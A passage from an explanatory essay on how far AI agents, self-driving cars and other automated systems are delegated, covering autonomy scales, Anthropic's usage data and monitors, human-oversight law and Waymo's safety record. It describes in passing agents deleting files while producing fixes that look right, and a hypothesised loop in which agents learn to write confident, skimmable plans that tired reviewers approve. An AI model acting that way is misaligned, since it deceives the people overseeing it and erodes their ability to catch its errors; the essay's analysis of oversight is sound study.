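The first and last rows differ even though both call level 5 "observer". Feng and colleagues' observer can only shut the agent down, whereas Safin and Balta's can intervene. The developer in this example can still redirect the agent, so the agent is at level 4 by Feng and colleagues' definition and level 5 by Safin and Balta's. A company that reports "level 4" would need to name the scale and list the user's controls.

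Separate grades for autonomy and reach are the most useful for the developer's decision, because they show how much the agent could do without approval. Safin and Balta argue that an agent with more autonomy should usually have less reach, because people have fewer chances to correct its errors. In one of their examples, a public office used an agent to sort incoming documents and email them to the right department. Staff at first approved each email. As the sorting became more accurate, the designers dropped that step and had the agent refer only low-confidence cases to a person. A wrong email still reached a human recipient who could notice the mistake. The argument is sensible, but Safin and Balta support it only with reasoning and two worked examples, and they don't measure how much reach is safe at a given level of autonomy.

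### Where the comparison with driving breaks down

A car at 70 mph needs continuous steering, but a coding agent works in separate steps, such as reading a file or running a test, and can usually wait an hour between them without harm. These pauses make approval prompts possible, whereas nobody could approve each movement of a steering wheel. They also make the fallback's job easier, since the developer often has time to read what the agent has done so far. But an agent that stops halfway through moving customer records to a new database may leave both copies unusable.

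The SAE levels describe one vehicle at a time, but one person can run many agents. If ten agents each ask for approval every three minutes, their user gets a prompt every 18 seconds. Each agent is at the same level as if it ran alone, but the user has a tenth of the time for each request. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects figures that suggest the scale this can reach. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time. By November, OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday.

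Agents also rarely have a fixed operating domain, and SAE International considers a level incomplete without one. The shop's agent might start in the discount code, read a web forum, install a new software package and then connect to the payment provider. Renewing such an agent's certificate whenever its tools or environment changed would be slow. What Safin and Balta call tool fencing may be more practical. The tool itself rejects any request outside set limits, which confines the agent roughly as barriers confine a driverless shuttle.

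The driving levels do not include reversibility, although it may be one of the better reasons to delegate a task. A developer can often restore yesterday's version of a file in seconds, while nobody can undo a car crash. Safin and Balta treat reversibility as a property of the action that approval does not change, so an email is just as hard to recall if a manager approved it. They recommend having agents write to a draft that becomes official only when someone releases it.

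Drivers may misunderstand their role, and users of AI agents often have even less information about theirs. In a study that Lassiter and Bent describe, some users misjudged when they had to take over. Others hesitated to send a prompt because they could not tell how much the agent would do in response.

### How much autonomy people give agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports what people did, whereas a scale describes the role a person is supposed to have. The paper draws on two sources. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, provided whole sessions. Anthropic's public API, through which other companies build products on its Claude models, covered thousands of customers but only as individual tool calls, such as running a program or sending a message. The researchers could not join these calls into sessions.

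Anthropic measured the length of turns in Claude Code. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks something or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was steady and did not jump when new models came out, so Anthropic thinks rising trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements all played a part. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, around the time the number of users doubled.

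Anthropic concludes that its models could handle more autonomy than people give them. It cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. But the five-hour figure measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model runs, and a 50% success rate is a poor reason to leave an agent unsupervised. Anthropic's internal data support its conclusion better. Between August and December 2025, the success rate on its staff's hardest tasks doubled while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

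Users also supervised the agent differently as they gained experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary.

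That is plausible, but there are other explanations. New users have to approve every action by default, so they can refuse a bad one without interrupting. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which go wrong more often. The study does not report what share of the agent's mistakes users catch, so we cannot tell whether people who interrupt more also stop more mistakes.

Claude stopped to ask questions more often than people interrupted it, and on the most complex tasks it asked more than twice as often as on the simplest. These were the most common reasons on each side:

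| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To give missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to carry on alone | 7% |
| To ask for passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
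| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change what they were asking for | 5% |

Only about a ninth of Claude's stops were requests for approval. Most were closer to the consultant role, because Claude needed a preference or a fact from the user. Whether Claude stopped at the right moments is unknown.

The researchers also sampled almost a million tool calls made through the API. They found that 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as limited permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on highly complex ones.

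These figures offer limited reassurance. Claude assigned the labels, and the researchers found by checking manually that it had sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds, although customers may also have people review the work later, where Anthropic cannot see them. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where changes are often easy to undo, so the irreversible share could be higher in other fields. Even 0.8% of the sample is about 8,000 actions, though some may have been simulated, because the researchers could not separate real use from tests.

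The data also come from a single provider, Anthropic, which sells the agents it studied. Anthropic recommends that governments not require a person to approve every action, arguing that such a rule would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Its data show that experienced users often prefer to work without such approvals, but do not show that working this way is as safe.

### Who makes the decisions

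Giving a whole coding session a single level on a scale can hide how people and the AI divide the work, as it did for repeat prescriptions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and sorted them into planning, such as what to build and what counts as finished, and execution, such as which files to change. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

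Each prompt set off about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. The number was about eight when the user made most of the execution decisions and 16 when Claude made most of the planning decisions. It also rose with the user's expertise, from about five for novices at the task to 12 for experts, who were best able to check the work.

Expert and intermediate users also did better, with 28 to 33% of their sessions ending in success backed by firm evidence such as passing tests, compared with 15% for novices. Anthropic compared similar tasks to reach these figures, but the ratings of expertise and success came from the same transcripts. One sign of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that went badly could have made its user look less expert. The study also leaves out non-interactive use, where nobody is there to answer the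 agent's questions. Anthropic says this is a substantial share of activity, and it is the closest to full delegation.

Pistillo and colleagues, citing Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, report that Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means level 4 on Epoch AI's scale. None of the measured work was fully autonomous. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, and Claude both investigated how staff did them and assigned the levels. The measure counts only tasks that reach level 4, so modest changes in many tasks just below that level could produce a large rise.

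Pistillo and colleagues take the increase to mean that companies are handing high-level decisions, such as safety assessments, to AI. The definition of level 4 does not support this interpretation, since a person still supervises and approves the output. They acknowledge that people still make the consequential decisions about whether to go ahead.

Automated monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and people read about 50 of them. A separate monitor checks actions before agents take them. IT之家 reports that in August this monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion agent decisions, too many for any human team to have checked one prompt at a time.

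## The case for keeping a person in command

People who want a person in command are usually happy to let AI do much of the work. They want a person to control the important decisions for two reasons. An unsupervised agent can do more damage, and some decisions need a person who can answer for them, even if the AI would have decided correctly.

### More control for the agent, more risk for people

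*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks AI software by how much of the software's operation the AI model controls.

| Level | What the model controls | What people still control |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Only its own output | Everything the program does |
| Router | Which path the program takes | What happens on each path |
| Tool call | How a function runs, including the tool and its settings | What the program does |
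| Multi-step agent | Which step comes next, and when to stop | Which functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | Everything, because it writes and runs new code | Nothing, in principle |

They then considered what happens to 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety, as an agent moves up the scale. A chatbot's mistake gives someone a wrong answer, but an agent that makes the same mistake early in a long task may build ten more steps on it before anyone looks. Steps that are harmless individually can also combine to do harm. An agent that can pay for groceries from someone's bank account can also empty the account.

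The last step up the scale matters most for security. At the first four levels, developers control which code the agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. At the last level, the agent writes and runs its own code, which can create security holes the developers never considered.

Mitchell and colleagues accept that some benefits grow with autonomy too, since a more autonomous agent needs less guidance and, if it is accurate, saves more time. But they think semi-autonomous agents offer a better balance of benefit and risk, and they found "no clear benefit" in full autonomy. They would apply the same limit to artificial general intelligence, if anyone builds it.

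Their historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when US computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. This is a good argument for a human check on an irreversible decision. It also shows that the person checking needs more than one source of information. The people on duty had other warning systems to consult, while the physician at the imaginary Clinic A had only the AI's summary.

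The paper draws on product descriptions, industry surveys and earlier research, and does not count incidents. The claim that risk grows with autonomy is therefore a judgement about how much an agent could do. That judgement is plausible, but it doesn't show whether a particular agent would cause more harm than the person it replaces.

The paper is also unclear about which agents it would rule out. The text defines a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run code "beyond predefined constraints", but the table mentions only writing and running new code. The online shop's coding agent routinely writes and runs new code, so the table puts it at the top level even if it needs approval before a fix goes live. Doctronic's renewal software would probably rank lower, even after physicians stop approving renewals in advance. The definition in the text is easier to defend because it would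 permit a coding agent that works inside limits it cannot change.

### Failures that nobody can list in advance

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that testing cannot show whether an agent is safe to leave alone, so someone has to judge its actions while it is running. People use agents because agents work out their own steps, which means nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions or every way one could fail. Testing long tasks also costs far more than testing single answers, and most organisations that use agents could not afford to do it thoroughly. Checking the finished work is not enough either, because an agent can delete a file along the way and still produce a fix that looks right.

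This argument is strong for an agent that can browse the web, install software and connect to a payment provider, but weaker for a system with a narrow operating domain. Although nobody can list every way a driverless shuttle might fail either, barriers limit the damage, and the operator can count failures over thousands of trips.

Showing that actions must be checked as they happen also does not show that a person must check them. Anthropic's automated monitor already checks actions as they happen. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi themselves recommend automated checks, but only for properties that need no judgement. The case for a person therefore depends on how many consequential actions need judgement, which the impossibility of complete testing does not establish.

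### Someone who can answer for the decision

Suppose a city stops a tenant's housing benefit because a form arrived four days late, and the tenant was in hospital that week. Software that enforces the deadline has made no error. The tenant needs someone who has the authority to waive the deadline and can explain the decision either way.

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, explains why government decisions are hard to automate. Public officials have to treat everyone alike, which favours fixed rules, but they also have to respond to individual circumstances, which requires discretion. An algorithm applies criteria that someone chose beforehand, so it handles unforeseen cases badly. People also have a right to learn of a decision against them and to challenge it, and automated systems often make both difficult.

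Part of this argument is dated, because most government algorithms in 2021 were scoring formulas, while a current language model could read the hospital's letter, recommend an exception and produce a fluent explanation. But the model could not be responsible for the result in the way an official is. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) points out that it is reasonable to hold people accountable because holding a machine accountable does not serve justice in the same way. A medical board can take away a physician's licence, which gives the physician a reason to be careful.

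Elish also draws on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who in 1996 described four obstacles to accountability for computer systems: many people contribute to a system, so no one person seems responsible; developers treat bugs as inevitable; users blame the computer; and companies own software without accepting liability for it. Naming a person to make the decisions is one way to overcome all four obstacles.

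This argument requires a responsible person, but that person does not have to approve each action. The head of the city's benefits office could be accountable for the software without reading every case. The tenant still needs someone to review the individual decision, because it requires discretion. A customer whose discount code failed probably needs only a refund and a company that accepts responsibility.

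### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The EU has written part of this view into law for "high-risk" AI systems, which include those that screen job applicants or assess whether someone can repay a loan. Under the current text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to:

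- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output;
- interpret that output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse what it produces;
- intervene, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

The developer must provide for each of these "as appropriate and proportionate", so the duty varies with the system's risks, its autonomy and where it operates. The organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, a law firm's copy of the Act's explanatory text, adds that developers should, where appropriate, build in limits that the system cannot override.

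The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely, such as by matching faces on a camera feed. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have each confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, which are some of the settings where a false match could do the most harm.

Under Article 14, a high-risk system could act without a person approving every action, while an employee watches and can reverse its decisions, although EU privacy law separately restricts significant decisions that involve no person at all. But Article 14 is hard to reconcile with full delegation, in which nobody has to check the system or act as a backup while it runs.

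The EU AI Act's high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law published that July. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover, such as lifts.

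Once Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies, much will depend on how "effectively" is interpreted. The article describes what overseers must be able to do but sets no minimum catch rate (the share of harmful or wrong actions that a reviewer stops). A company could give a trained employee a clear display and a stop button without finding out whether that employee notices mistakes.

### The moral crumple zone

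The main objection to keeping a person in command is that the person may be blamed without having had real control. Elish calls this a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The human operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the people who built it.

Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from a different tank, which stayed full. They concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks a front-page headline blamed "human error". Managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident but kept the reactor running.

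The second case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The aircraft's angle to the airflow became so steep that the computer treated its readings as invalid and silenced the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this aircraft. Under the certification rules, an autopilot was working correctly if it gave the pilots the specified time to take over, so by that standard the autopilot had not failed and only the pilots could be blamed.

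Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its software misclassified the pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the Volvo's own automatic braking. Within days, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Prosecutors later declined to charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation.

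The operators in these cases did make serious mistakes, and police said the Uber driver had been streaming a television show. But Elish argues that they were blamed out of proportion to the control they had. Three accidents cannot show how often this happens, and Elish includes a counterexample. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the blame went to its manufacturer. The technicians could not have seen the fault, and investigators had spent months on it before the story became public. Operators seem most likely to be blamed when an accident is sudden and public and it looks as though they could have prevented it.

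A company that adds an approval prompt gets a record that a named employee agreed to each action, whether or not the employee had time to read it. Utah's agreement with Doctronic avoids this problem by protecting clinicians who are only the named prescriber. But a patient harmed by a bad renewal would then have to turn to the company or the state for an answer.

### Oversight as a reason to adopt bad systems

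Green's broader objection is that a requirement for human oversight can make an unsuitable system look acceptable. Green examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input.

Green argues that bans on solely automated decisions, rules that give people discretion, and rules that require meaningful human input are all unlikely to work. An agency can escape a ban by having someone click a button. Discretion helps only if people know when to overrule the machine, and Green cites many studies in which they did not. None of the policies that called for meaningful input defined it precisely.

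*Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016) shows how the reasoning can become circular. The state's supreme court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, software that estimates whether a defendant will be arrested again, if they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that if the score must not change any sentence, there is no reason to use it. If it is supposed to improve sentences, it has to change some of them, and the court should have asked whether it was good enough to do so.

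Oversight can also shift blame from leaders to their subordinates. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" detective work. The same chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective could have investigated properly, but the department's leaders had chosen to use the system.

Green would require an agency to justify an algorithm before adopting it. The agency would have to show in writing that the decision is suitable for an algorithm, and provide experimental evidence that its staff can oversee the system. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Green would have people decide alone when a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has proved trustworthy, Green would let the algorithm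 do most or all of the deciding, because too much human involvement could make the results worse.

The accountability argument still holds under Green's critique, but the responsible person becomes the head of the agency instead of a frontline worker. The critique is less useful for AI agents, because Green was writing about software that makes one prediction at a time. An agency could test staff on a thousand risk scores, but it would be much harder to test them on everything an agent might do.

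### Moving responsibility out of the driver's seat

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 takes a similar approach to cars. Before a car can legally drive itself, the government must authorise it, and a company must take responsibility for how it drives. The person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge". While the car is driving itself, that person commits no offence if it speeds or runs a red light. They are still responsible for things like insurance and making sure children wear seat belts.

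If the car cannot continue, it issues a "transition demand", and the user-in-charge becomes responsible for driving again when the time allowed for taking over ends. A car that needs no user-in-charge must have a licensed operator. The Act also makes it a crime for the company to withhold safety information from regulators or give them false safety information, and a named individual at the company can be liable too. The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

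The Act separates accountability for a system from moment-to-moment control of it, which the person-in-command view tends to join. It keeps human accountability but places it with people who can change the software. It does not fully remove the moral crumple zone, because a user-in-charge who responds badly to a transition demand can still be blamed. It also would not have protected the Uber driver, who was supervising a prototype that no government had authorised to drive itself.

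### Designing the work around the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi accept much of this criticism, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone supervising an agent has to pursue their own goal, follow the agent's plan and judge each request, often faster than they can read. After enough requests, many people stop paying attention to what they approve. They also get less practice at the work they are supposed to judge.

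The paper describes how this could become self-reinforcing. Developers may treat approvals as evidence of good work and use them to train the next version of the agent. If tired reviewers approve any plan that sounds confident and is easy to skim, training will reward such plans. Each step is plausible, but the paper presents the full loop as a possibility, not as something observed.

They conclude that oversight needs as much design work as the agent's capabilities. Developers have to build software that keeps reviewers thinking, and employers have to organise the work so that reviewers can stay alert. At the online shop, four of the main remedies might look like this:

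- **Deliberate friction.** Before showing the agent's diagnosis of the discount bug, the software makes the developer write down their own. For a risky change, it might also ask what evidence would change the developer's mind.
- **Planted errors.** The shop occasionally slips a change that it knows to be faulty into the queue, with a safeguard so that it cannot go live. A reviewer who approves it may need a break, a different task or more training.
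- **Rotation.** Reviewers switch between tasks, and sometimes fix bugs without AI.
- **Separation of roles.** Someone who will earn a bonus for shipping the fix does not also approve it.

The paper reports no experiments of its own, and the evidence it cites for these remedies is uneven.

| Remedy | What researchers have studied | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | Experiments on AI-assisted decisions and writing | Whether the effect lasts through months of approval prompts |
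| Planted errors | Airport baggage screening, where the X-ray display shows staff images of fake threats | Results for people who review agents |
| Rotation | Experiments on moving tasks between people and automation, and on supervising several drones | Results for people who review agents |
| Separation of roles | An analysis of what effective oversight requires, but no cited experiment | Any measurement of its effect on the catch rate |

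Friction, meaning design that makes people think before accepting AI advice, has the most direct support. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found in 2021 that it reduced people's reliance on wrong advice. But users may dislike such designs, so a company that competes on convenience has a reason to leave them out.

The paper also suggests monitoring the reviewers. An employer might look for review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same. Two proposed measures are new and untested. One tracks whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise, and the other tracks whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its reviewer tires. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, which an employer could later use to judge performance. Reviewers who know they are being monitored might also leave each request open for an extra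 minute without reading it.

A test with planted errors is harder to fool in this way, provided that the errors resemble the agent's real mistakes. It also lets the employer estimate what share of errors reviewers catch, which a stop button or a log of approvals cannot do. However, reviewers must spend time on faulty work that the agent never produced, and the most serious failures may be ones that nobody thought to plant.

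## The case for full delegation within fixed limits

Reviewers sometimes stop reading the requests, which is also an argument for doing without reviewers. Supporters of full delegation would rather have a machine do all of a small job than most of a large one under human supervision. They think automation becomes safer by narrowing the job until the machine no longer needs a person as a check or backup.

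### The argument against the middle levels

When a system takes over steering and speed, the driver's job becomes waiting for it to make a mistake. Mistakes are rare, and people are bad at staying alert for something that hardly ever happens. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that engineers automate a job because the machine does it better than the operator, and then ask the operator to make sure the machine is doing it properly.

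Suppose a car's driving system makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles, and an alert driver catches 99 out of 100. One mistake gets through every 100,000 miles. Engineers then improve the system so that it makes a mistake only every 10,000 miles. The driver now has so little to do that they catch only 90 out of 100, and one mistake still gets through every 100,000 miles. These numbers are invented, and real drivers may not relax that much, but any fall in the catch rate cancels part of the improvement.

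By this argument, a designer has two good options. One is to keep the driver in control and have the machine help, as automatic emergency braking does. The other is to build a system that drives itself, and to restrict it to places where it needs no driver. A narrow operating domain makes testing easier and stops designers from relying on a driver to take over when the system fails.

But if the company in this example removed a driver who catches 90% of mistakes, ten times as many would get through. To match the supervised system, the unsupervised one would have to go 100,000 miles between dangerous mistakes. The boredom of supervisors is therefore not enough to justify full delegation, which needs a system that is much more reliable or much better at stopping safely.

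### Google's sleeping commuter

In 2013 Google's self-driving unit, which later became Waymo, lent partly automated cars to a handful of employees with long highway commutes. The employees had to agree to watch the road at all times, according to Jalopnik's *Google's Waymo Asked People To Test Its Semi-Autonomous Car Tech*. Google told them it would be watching through cameras and would take the car away from anyone who broke the rules.

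When Google tested an autopilot feature, cameras showed people putting on make-up and playing with their phones at up to 56 mph, John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, told reporters (Arab News, *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel*, 2017). Business Insider reports that Google shut the project down after one employee fell asleep at about 55 mph. Krafcik said the drivers found it hard to take over because they had "lost contextual awareness" (The Drive, *Google axed autopilot feature after catching drivers sleeping behind the wheel*). Google stopped developing features that relied on a driver to take over in a dangerous situation, and worked on cars that would not need one.

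This was a small internal test, and the public account came years later from a company promoting driverless cars. The test does not show how common this behaviour is or whether it made the commutes more dangerous than ordinary driving. Takeover experiments and crashes of Level 2 cars are better evidence on both points. Still, these drivers knew the rules and knew their employer was filming them, so clearer instructions would probably not have solved the problem.

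### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's robotaxis are Level 4 cars, and by November 2026 they were operating in 15 US cities, according to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. By the end of June they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo publishes this comparison with human drivers:

| Crashes involving | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
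|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag opening in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag opening in the vehicle being counted | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% fewer |

These figures include crashes that were somebody else's fault. The human rates come from police crash records and official mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo adjusts them to reflect the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes, because drivers fail to report about 32% of those to the police.

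Waymo charts 95% confidence intervals for these results, and the overall reductions are statistically significant. However, the published figures imply only about three serious crashes for Waymo, compared with about 58 at the human rate. A standard calculation for rare, independent events puts the true reduction in serious crashes between about 85% and 99%. Waymo does not report deaths separately because its cars have not driven far enough for a statistically meaningful comparison.

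Waymo itself did most of the research behind this comparison. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues set out the method in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper covering 56.7 million miles. The largest improvement was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark (confidence interval 87% to 99%).

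The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, published its own analysis in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS researchers removed duplicate reports and incidents that were not real crashes, then judged which of the rest an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. By that standard, Waymo had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers. It had 76% fewer in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. For injury crashes the reduction was 81%, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

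IIHS still depended on mileage that Waymo volunteered. Other companies do not provide theirs, so nobody can calculate their crash rates, and IIHS thinks the federal reporting system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the types of crash that driverless cars and people have, which does not require mileage. It can therefore include the other companies, but it cannot show which of them crash more often.

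Another criticism is that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so today's cars may differ from those that produced its crash record. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, made this point in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). Waymo replies that recent miles make up a growing share of the total, and that splitting the data by software version would leave too few crashes to analyse.

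Another common complaint is that the average human driver is a low bar, since the average includes drunk drivers and people in old cars. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years. This comparison leaves out older cars but still includes drunk drivers.

Waymo's record is strong evidence for delegating driving on the city streets where it operates. It is weaker evidence against the middle levels of automation, because the comparison is with human drivers rather than people supervising an automated car. A Waymo with an attentive supervisor might be safer still, but it would cost more to run, and the supervisor might fall asleep.

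### The people who advise the car

When a Waymo car encounters something its software cannot interpret, it can send a question to a remote worker. The worker gives advice but the software still controls the car, so the advisory role belongs to the person rather than the AI.

About 70 remote assistance workers were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice not control*. One worker for every 43 cars would be far too few to watch them all. The workers are based in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, and they do not drive the cars. Only a US team that responds to crashes and other safety incidents could move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

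The arrangement failed in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car stopped and sent a worker in Michigan a query about whether the vehicle ahead was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. The NTSB found that six vehicles in total passed the bus, and nobody was hurt. The car followed the worker's wrong advice, as a physician might follow a machine's.

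US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote workers. All seven claimed their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but Markey's office argues that the Austin case casts doubt on this.

Reimer says what Waymo does "is not autonomous driving", because of the people behind the scenes. Waymo says an outside audit found its system autonomous by industry standards. The more useful test is whether the car can wait safely if nobody answers its request for help. If it can, the worker only helps it get moving again and is not its fallback. The car in Austin was already stopped, so it probably did not need an answer to stay safe, and it would have done better without one.

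### Failures that crash rates miss

The Austin incident was one of many in which Waymo cars passed stopped school buses. Waymo updated its software in late 2025 to fix the problem, but most of the violations came after the update, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). In November 2026 the US highway safety regulator began investigating whether the fix had worked. The Austin school district had asked Waymo to stop operating during school bus hours, but Waymo refused. A human driver who kept passing stopped school buses would eventually lose their licence. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, asks what rule a company should use to decide when to pull its cars off the road once there is proof that they are breaking traffic laws.

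Waymo did worse on freeways. It began offering freeway rides in California in November 2025. After cars entered construction zones in May 2026, it paused freeway rides nationwide and brought them back gradually from late July. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports 11 more incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November. In a separate incident, a car briefly drove onto the shoulder to get around police who were deliberately slowing traffic.

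California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo again stopped freeway rides everywhere and later filed two recalls, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One recall concerns closed freeway lanes, and at the end of November Waymo's only remedy was to keep the cars off freeways. The other followed a collision and concerns officers directing traffic by hand. Waymo had finished the software update for this problem before it filed the recall.

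None of the closed-lane incidents caused a collision or an injury, so they would not appear in the crash table. The human benchmark also leaves out freeways. A low crash rate on city streets is very weak evidence of how the same car will behave around a road crew at night.

The fixed limits did help here, because California could remove freeways from the operating domain without shutting down the city service. A routing system can reliably keep a car off a freeway, but keeping it out of a lane that closed an hour ago is harder because the car has to detect the closure itself.

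Crashes also happen within the limits. In January 2026 a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph hit a child near a school in Santa Monica. The NTSB reports minor injuries and is still investigating. A single crash cannot show whether an attentive human driver would have stopped in time.

### Why two carmakers gave up on Level 3

If the argument against the middle levels is right, Level 3 should run into trouble because it still relies on the driver as the fallback. In 2026 BMW dropped its Level 3 system and Mercedes-Benz paused its own. These decisions are consistent with the argument but don't prove it.

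BMW and Mercedes had commercial reasons for dropping their systems. BMW's cost €6,000 and worked only on motorways at up to 60 km/h, which in practice meant traffic jams. Mercedes's worked at up to 95 km/h. heise's *Autonomous Driving* reports that BMW cited limited customer benefit and a lack of demand, and that Mercedes dropped the option from its revised S-Class for lack of interest. electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* adds that BMW's system needed expensive lidar, a sensor that measures distance with lasers. Neither company said that drivers had failed to take back control.

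Both carmakers replaced Level 3 with Level 2, so their drivers must watch the road again, which is closer to the job that Google's commuters did badly. BMW's new motorway assistant works at up to 130 km/h, and the package that includes it costs €1,450 on the iX3. Buyers apparently preferred a cheaper system that works at normal speeds to one that let them answer emails in a traffic jam.

Level 3 continues in China, which in December 2025 approved two models for trials on designated roads, one from Changan in Chongqing and one from BAIC's Arcfox brand in Beijing. Those trials may eventually provide better evidence about handoffs than the German cars did.

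### Eye screening without an eye specialist

LumineticsCore, the software that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease, performs a much narrower task than a robotaxi. It analyzes only photographs taken with a particular camera, of adults with diabetes who have not already been diagnosed with the eye disease. It returns one of two results or rejects the photographs as too poor to read.

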